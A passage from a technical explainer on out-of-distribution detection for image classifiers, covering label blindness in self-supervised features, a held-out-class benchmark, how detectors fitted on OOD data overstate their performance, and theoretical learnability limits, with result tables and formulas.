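| MVOL | faint traces of familiar classes | 300,000 outlier images | training on the outliers |
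| Non-semantic exploration | class evidence that survives changes of style | none | ten extra adjustment steps per image |

After training, all of these methods can run with a single network, whereas DRL needs two. Domain filtering also needs a second network, but it is the better choice for out-of-domain inputs if there is enough compute to run both, because teacher-guided training recovers only part of the frozen teacher's ability to detect them.

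For unseen classes close to CIFAR-10, PL-KD raised AUROC from 87.5% to 91.9%, a larger gain than DRL's 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to run a second network at test time. Neither result shows which features the networks used. Teacher-guided training has the clearest mechanism for teaching a network about the body, and the digit-and-vehicle test suggested for DRL would also suit it if the teacher's features represent the vehicle.

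## When do extra features fail to help?

Extra features fail to help when they don't distinguish new classes from familiar ones. Networks trained without labels are particularly at risk, because they can often solve their training task without learning anything about the classes. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang and colleagues call this failure label blindness and prove that it must occur under certain conditions.

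### The label blindness theorem

One example is a dataset of faces labelled by expression, such as anger, fear or happiness. A SimCLR network can usually match altered copies of the same photograph by recognising the person. It needs the expression only to tell apart two photographs of the same person. In the heat maps that Yang and colleagues made for such a network, the eyebrows and mouth had little influence.

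The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The input has two independent parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the person and the expression.
- $X_1$ alone determines the answer to the training task, and $X_2$ alone determines the class label $Y$.
- The ID data contain only some of the classes, and nothing but the label decides which images to include.
- The representation $Z$ is sufficient for the training task and minimises the information bottleneck loss.

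The conclusion is that $I(Y;Z)=0$, so the features hold zero bits about the expression.

The proof has two steps. First, the smallest representation that identifies the person contains nothing independent of the person, by the same reasoning as in the domain feature collapse theorem. Second, choosing ID classes that exclude surprised faces doesn't change the training task. Because person and expression are independent, removing every surprised face from the training set leaves the same mix of people, so training does no more than before to make the network learn expressions.

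Real tasks are rarely fully independent of the labels, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover tasks that are nearly independent. With seven equally common expressions and no information about which one is present, at least 86% of guesses will be wrong. Half a bit of information lowers that minimum only to about 51%.

Like the theorem about domains, this one doesn't determine how the network responds to an expression that wasn't in its training data. A wide-open mouth might still produce unusual features, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

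### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Yang and colleagues designed the adjacent OOD benchmark to test for label blindness. They hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD, train on the rest, and repeat this with three different splits. In a facial expression dataset, for example, the same person may appear in the ID set with an expression used in training and in the OOD set with one that was held out.

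They argue that almost every deployed system can receive such inputs. For example, a dataset of diseases collected today can't include diseases that appear later. Their formal proof is less persuasive because it relies on the chance that a finite random sample misses a class. For two equally common classes and 100 examples, that chance is less than one in $10^{29}$.

The benchmark uses three datasets: faces with seven expressions, cars of 196 models, and 101 kinds of food. The label-trained baseline is a ResNet-50 with MSP as its score. Yang and colleagues compared it with four other approaches:

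- SimCLR features, scored by nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance.
- Features from a network trained only to predict rotations, with the same two scores.
- Diffusion inpainting, in which a generative model fills in hidden squares of an image. The score is the difference between the original and the reconstruction.
- CLIPN, a model pretrained on captioned images, which compares an image with the names of the ID classes and needs no training on the dataset itself.

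The table gives average AUROC in per cent, with the best score for each approach on each dataset:

| Approach | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained network, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 46.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion inpainting | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Plain MSP beat every method that trained on the images without labels. SimCLR was close to chance on faces and cars. With nearest-neighbour distance, its features separated faces from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.7%, but detected unseen expressions with an AUROC of only 52.0%. The features contained plenty of information about the images but very little about expressions.

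CLIPN did better than the label-trained network on cars and food, and worse on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining captions. Many captions name the make and model of a car, while pictures captioned "angry" often show no human face, and one shows a fist. CLIPN's success is therefore evidence that extra features help when they relate to the classes. Its pretraining may also have included the "unseen" car models by name, an advantage that a detector can't count on.

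The gap between MSP and SimCLR was smaller when the classes looked less alike. With a quarter of CIFAR-10's classes held out, MSP had an AUROC of 85.3% and SimCLR 77.6%, and both varied widely between splits.

Training on labels didn't solve the problem either. The label-trained network's FPR95 was between 81% and 89% on the three main datasets, so extra features have plenty of room to help. But those features have to relate to the classes. If a network recognises expressions by the mouth, a second network that uses the eyebrows could reveal a mismatch, but one that identifies the person could not. The frozen DINOv2 teacher, which scored unseen colon tissue as more familiar than the training tissue, seems to have the same weakness.

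### When labels help most

The benchmark tests substitutes for labels. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, study what happens when labels are an addition to learning without them. They represent the training images as a graph. Without labels, the connection $w(x,x')$ between two images is the probability of producing both by altering the same original. Labels add connections within each class:

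$$w_{\text{labels}}(x,x') = \phi_u\, w(x,x') + \phi_l \sum_i q_i(x)\,q_i(x')$$

Here $q_i(x)$ is the probability of producing $x$ by altering an image of class $i$, and $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the weight of each part. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix of connections, and they tend to place strongly connected images close together. An OOD image's position then depends on its connections to the ID images.

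Suppose the training classes are two breeds of cat, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the OOD inputs are a third breed, Scottish Fold. A network trained without labels may place all three in the same region of feature space. Training with labels moves each training breed into its own cluster and can leave the third breed outside both. If the OOD inputs were dogs, the network would probably separate them from the cats even without labels, so labels would help less.

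The theorem gives a lower bound on the benefit of labels. This lower bound is larger when OOD images are closely connected to ID images and the ID images are sparsely connected to each other without labels. However, the theorem compares upper bounds on the error with and without labels, so it doesn't directly prove that the errors themselves differ by that amount.

Du and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, using either part of the OOD test dataset or a separate collection of 300,000 random images. FPR95 without and with labels was:

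| OOD test images | Classifier fitted on the same OOD dataset | Classifier fitted on random images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.2 → 58.3 | 94.5 → 91.1 |
| House numbers | 0.09 → 0.07 | 75.6 → 68.7 |
| Textures | 0.37 → 0.24 | 86.4 → 86.4 |
| Places and scenes | 0.68 → 0.44 | 75.4 → 66.6 |

With the random images, labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by an average of 6.1 points on the far datasets, as the theory predicts. The FPR95 results fit the theory less clearly, since labels reduced FPR95 more on scenes (8.8 points) than on CIFAR-10 (3.5 points).

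The network "with labels" also kept the unlabelled part of the objective, so these results support combining labels with other training signals but don't show that labels alone are enough.

The difference between the two columns is much larger than the effect of labels. A linear classifier fitted on some of the house numbers accepted almost none of the rest, but one fitted on random images accepted more than two-thirds of them. The features could separate house numbers from CIFAR-100, but the classifier learned to use them that way only when it was fitted on house numbers.

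### Novelty or dataset identity?

A classifier that has seen house numbers may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Lee and Kang measured this effect across 17 architectures. They tested fitted detectors on new images from the OOD dataset used in the fitting, as is usual, and also on a dataset left out of it. They call the gap between the two AUROCs "inflation".

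As a baseline, they use a score with nothing to fit. Let $d_c$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features, scaled to length one, to the mean of class $c$. The score is

$$\log \min_c d_c - \log \mathrm{Var}_c(d_c)$$

and higher values mean less familiar inputs. It flags an input that is far from every class mean and about equally far from all of them.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual / held out | CIFAR-100, usual / held out |
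|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nothing fitted | 89.13 / 89.13 | 80.84 / 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 89.40 / 89.41 | 80.74 / 80.73 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary scores | 92.09 / 90.15 | 85.23 / 80.42 |
| Linear fit to all feature directions | 98.91 / 91.65 | 94.51 / 74.70 |
| Small neural network on all features | 99.08 / 91.41 | 94.21 / 74.54 |

The more freedom a detector has to use the features, the more of its apparent gain disappears on a new OOD dataset. The effect is even larger at a practical threshold, where FPR95 for the linear fit to all feature directions rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

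Ordinary overfitting from too many parameters doesn't explain this. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and varied the size of a neural network from 13 parameters to about 540,000. Inflation grew by only 1.6 points, and the held-out AUROC barely changed.

### Two controls for class identity

Lee and Kang attribute this to the fitted detector learning which training classes an OOD dataset happens to resemble. Suppose the training classes are cat, dog and truck. Wolves might have distances of 5, 3 and 9 from the three class means, while buses have distances of 9, 5 and 3. A detector fitted on wolves could learn to flag inputs moderately close to dogs, which wouldn't help with buses. Sorting the distances first turns both inputs into (3, 5, 9), so a detector fitted on one also works on the other.

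The first control makes this comparison on real data. One linear detector receives the distances to all the class means in a fixed order, and the other receives the same distances sorted, which removes the information about which class each belongs to. Inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the fixed order, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 with the sorted distances. It was higher with the fixed order for all 17 architectures.

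Class identity did help slightly on ImageNet, where the unsorted distances gave a held-out AUROC of 90.1%, against 88.9% for the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100, the unsorted distances did worse by 3.9 points.

The second control compares the 13 summary scores, which ignore class identity, with 13 random directions in feature space, which don't. Both fits have 13 parameters. On ImageNet, inflation was 1.9 points for the summary scores and 10.9 for the random directions. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.8 and 20.4. This control is less clean than the first because researchers designed the summary scores to detect OOD inputs, so the scores and the random directions differ in more than class identity.

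A formula for linear detectors accounts for most of the effect. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of OOD dataset $t$, after rescaling each direction by its spread. A detector fitted on that dataset points along $\Delta_t$ and gets the full benefit of its length. A detector fitted on other datasets points along their average shift, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and gets only the part of the shift in that direction. The loss of separation is

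$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

For the 13 summary scores on ImageNet, the average shift length was 1.61 and the average cosine was 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.18. The measured loss was 0.17. For the 13 random directions, the averages were 0.55 and 0.403, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.33. The measured loss was 0.41. The random directions lost more, even though their shifts were shorter, because different OOD datasets moved the features in different directions. Across 274 combinations of input and network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

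The evidence covers two benchmarks and two kinds of fitted detector. Inflation also fell as Lee and Kang added more OOD datasets to the training set, and was still falling when they ran out of datasets. A much more varied collection might therefore teach a detector to recognize novelty more generally.

### What this means for weakly label-related features

DRL doesn't fit anything to OOD data, so Lee and Kang's results don't refute the case for it. Its score, the largest averaged probability, also doesn't depend on which class has that probability.

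The choice of $\epsilon$ is probably a minor concern. In Lee and Kang's study, choosing one constant on a validation dataset did not inflate the results, and choosing it separately for each test dataset added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Zhao and Cao used a single value throughout, so any benefit from seeing the test results was probably smaller. However, $\epsilon$ affects the training of a whole network, so it might behave differently from the constant in Lee and Kang's study.

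Higher AUROC on one OOD dataset may not show that extra features help in general, because the features may be responding to that dataset's source or style. DRL's largest gains on CIFAR-10 were on dog and pet photographs, which mostly show familiar kinds of animal, so differences in source or style probably contributed. When Li and colleagues selected feature directions using one OOD dataset, detection of other OOD datasets got worse.

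Holding out classes from a single dataset removes most of these clues, because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same source. A second network that learned the dog's body should still help here if the held-out animals have different bodies. If it doesn't, the earlier gains probably came from differences between datasets.

### Why no detector works on everything

Even perfect results on many datasets can't guarantee that a detector will work on the next one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, formalize this by calling OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more ID data, approaches the best performance that any rule in its family can achieve. The algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

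If those pairs can be anything at all, OOD detection isn't learnable by any non-trivial family of rules. One reason is that ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of ID images and 50% of OOD images are blurred beyond recognition, and a detector must accept or reject all of them:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Errors from accepting blurred images | Errors from rejecting them |
|---|---|---|
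| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

The training data are the same in both rows, but the right choice depends on how common OOD inputs are. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. But different OOD distributions can overlap with different ID images, so no single ranking is best for all of them.

Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a counterexample in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The training data include some of the acceptable numbers, but there is no way to tell from them which of the remaining numbers is forbidden. The example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of rules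 is simple enough and includes a perfect rule.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, in the case without overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of distributions, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are OOD. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

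Fang and colleagues identify several conditions that make OOD detection learnable. For example, a large enough network can learn it if the number of possible inputs is finite and ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. The number of possible digital images of CIFAR-10's size is finite, but it is about $10^{7398}$. Without a further assumption, any image missing from the training set could be OOD, so the guarantee has little practical value.

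Fang and colleagues prove that another condition, which they call compatibility, is necessary and sufficient when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. For each of these distributions, one rule must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. A third guarantee applies when ID and OOD inputs together cover a known region fairly evenly and some available rule separates them perfectly. Any part of the region with no ID data must then be OOD.

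Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Under the weaker one, an algorithm eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution. Under the stronger one, a single number is enough for every distribution allowed. All the rows below assume no overlap:

| Further assumption | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
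| A known limit on how sharply the ID or OOD density changes | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region | only in one dimension | only in one dimension |
| A convex ID region and a continuous ID distribution | yes | only in one dimension |

If the minimum distance $\tau$ between ID and OOD inputs is known, the algorithm accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example. This is nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$ and a fixed threshold. A limit on how sharply the OOD density changes has a similar effect. The density is zero at every ID point and can rise only gradually, so few OOD inputs lie very close to the training data.

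For a convex region, the algorithm accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. In two or more dimensions, it can fail if most ID inputs lie on the region's boundary. If they lie on a circle, for example, any finite sample gives a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the algorithm rejects every other point on the circle. This failure cannot happen if the distribution is continuous.

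Fang and colleagues call near-OOD detection an open problem because some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri's density condition covers some near-OOD cases, but a developer would have to know the limit in advance. Another option is to collect information about the OOD inputs. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that also learn from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

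A detector that works on features needs ID and OOD inputs to be far apart in feature space, not just in pixel space. Adding a feature such as the dog's body can create that distance for some OOD inputs.

Extra features also increase the number of training examples needed to cover the familiar inputs. If one feature varies between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1, five well-placed examples cover the range. If ten features vary independently over the same range, covering the space takes at least 3.9 billion. Real features are correlated and fill much less of the space, so they require fewer examples. Still, each added feature spreads out the familiar inputs as well as the unfamiliar ones, and it helps only if it separates the two groups by more than it spreads out the familiar inputs.
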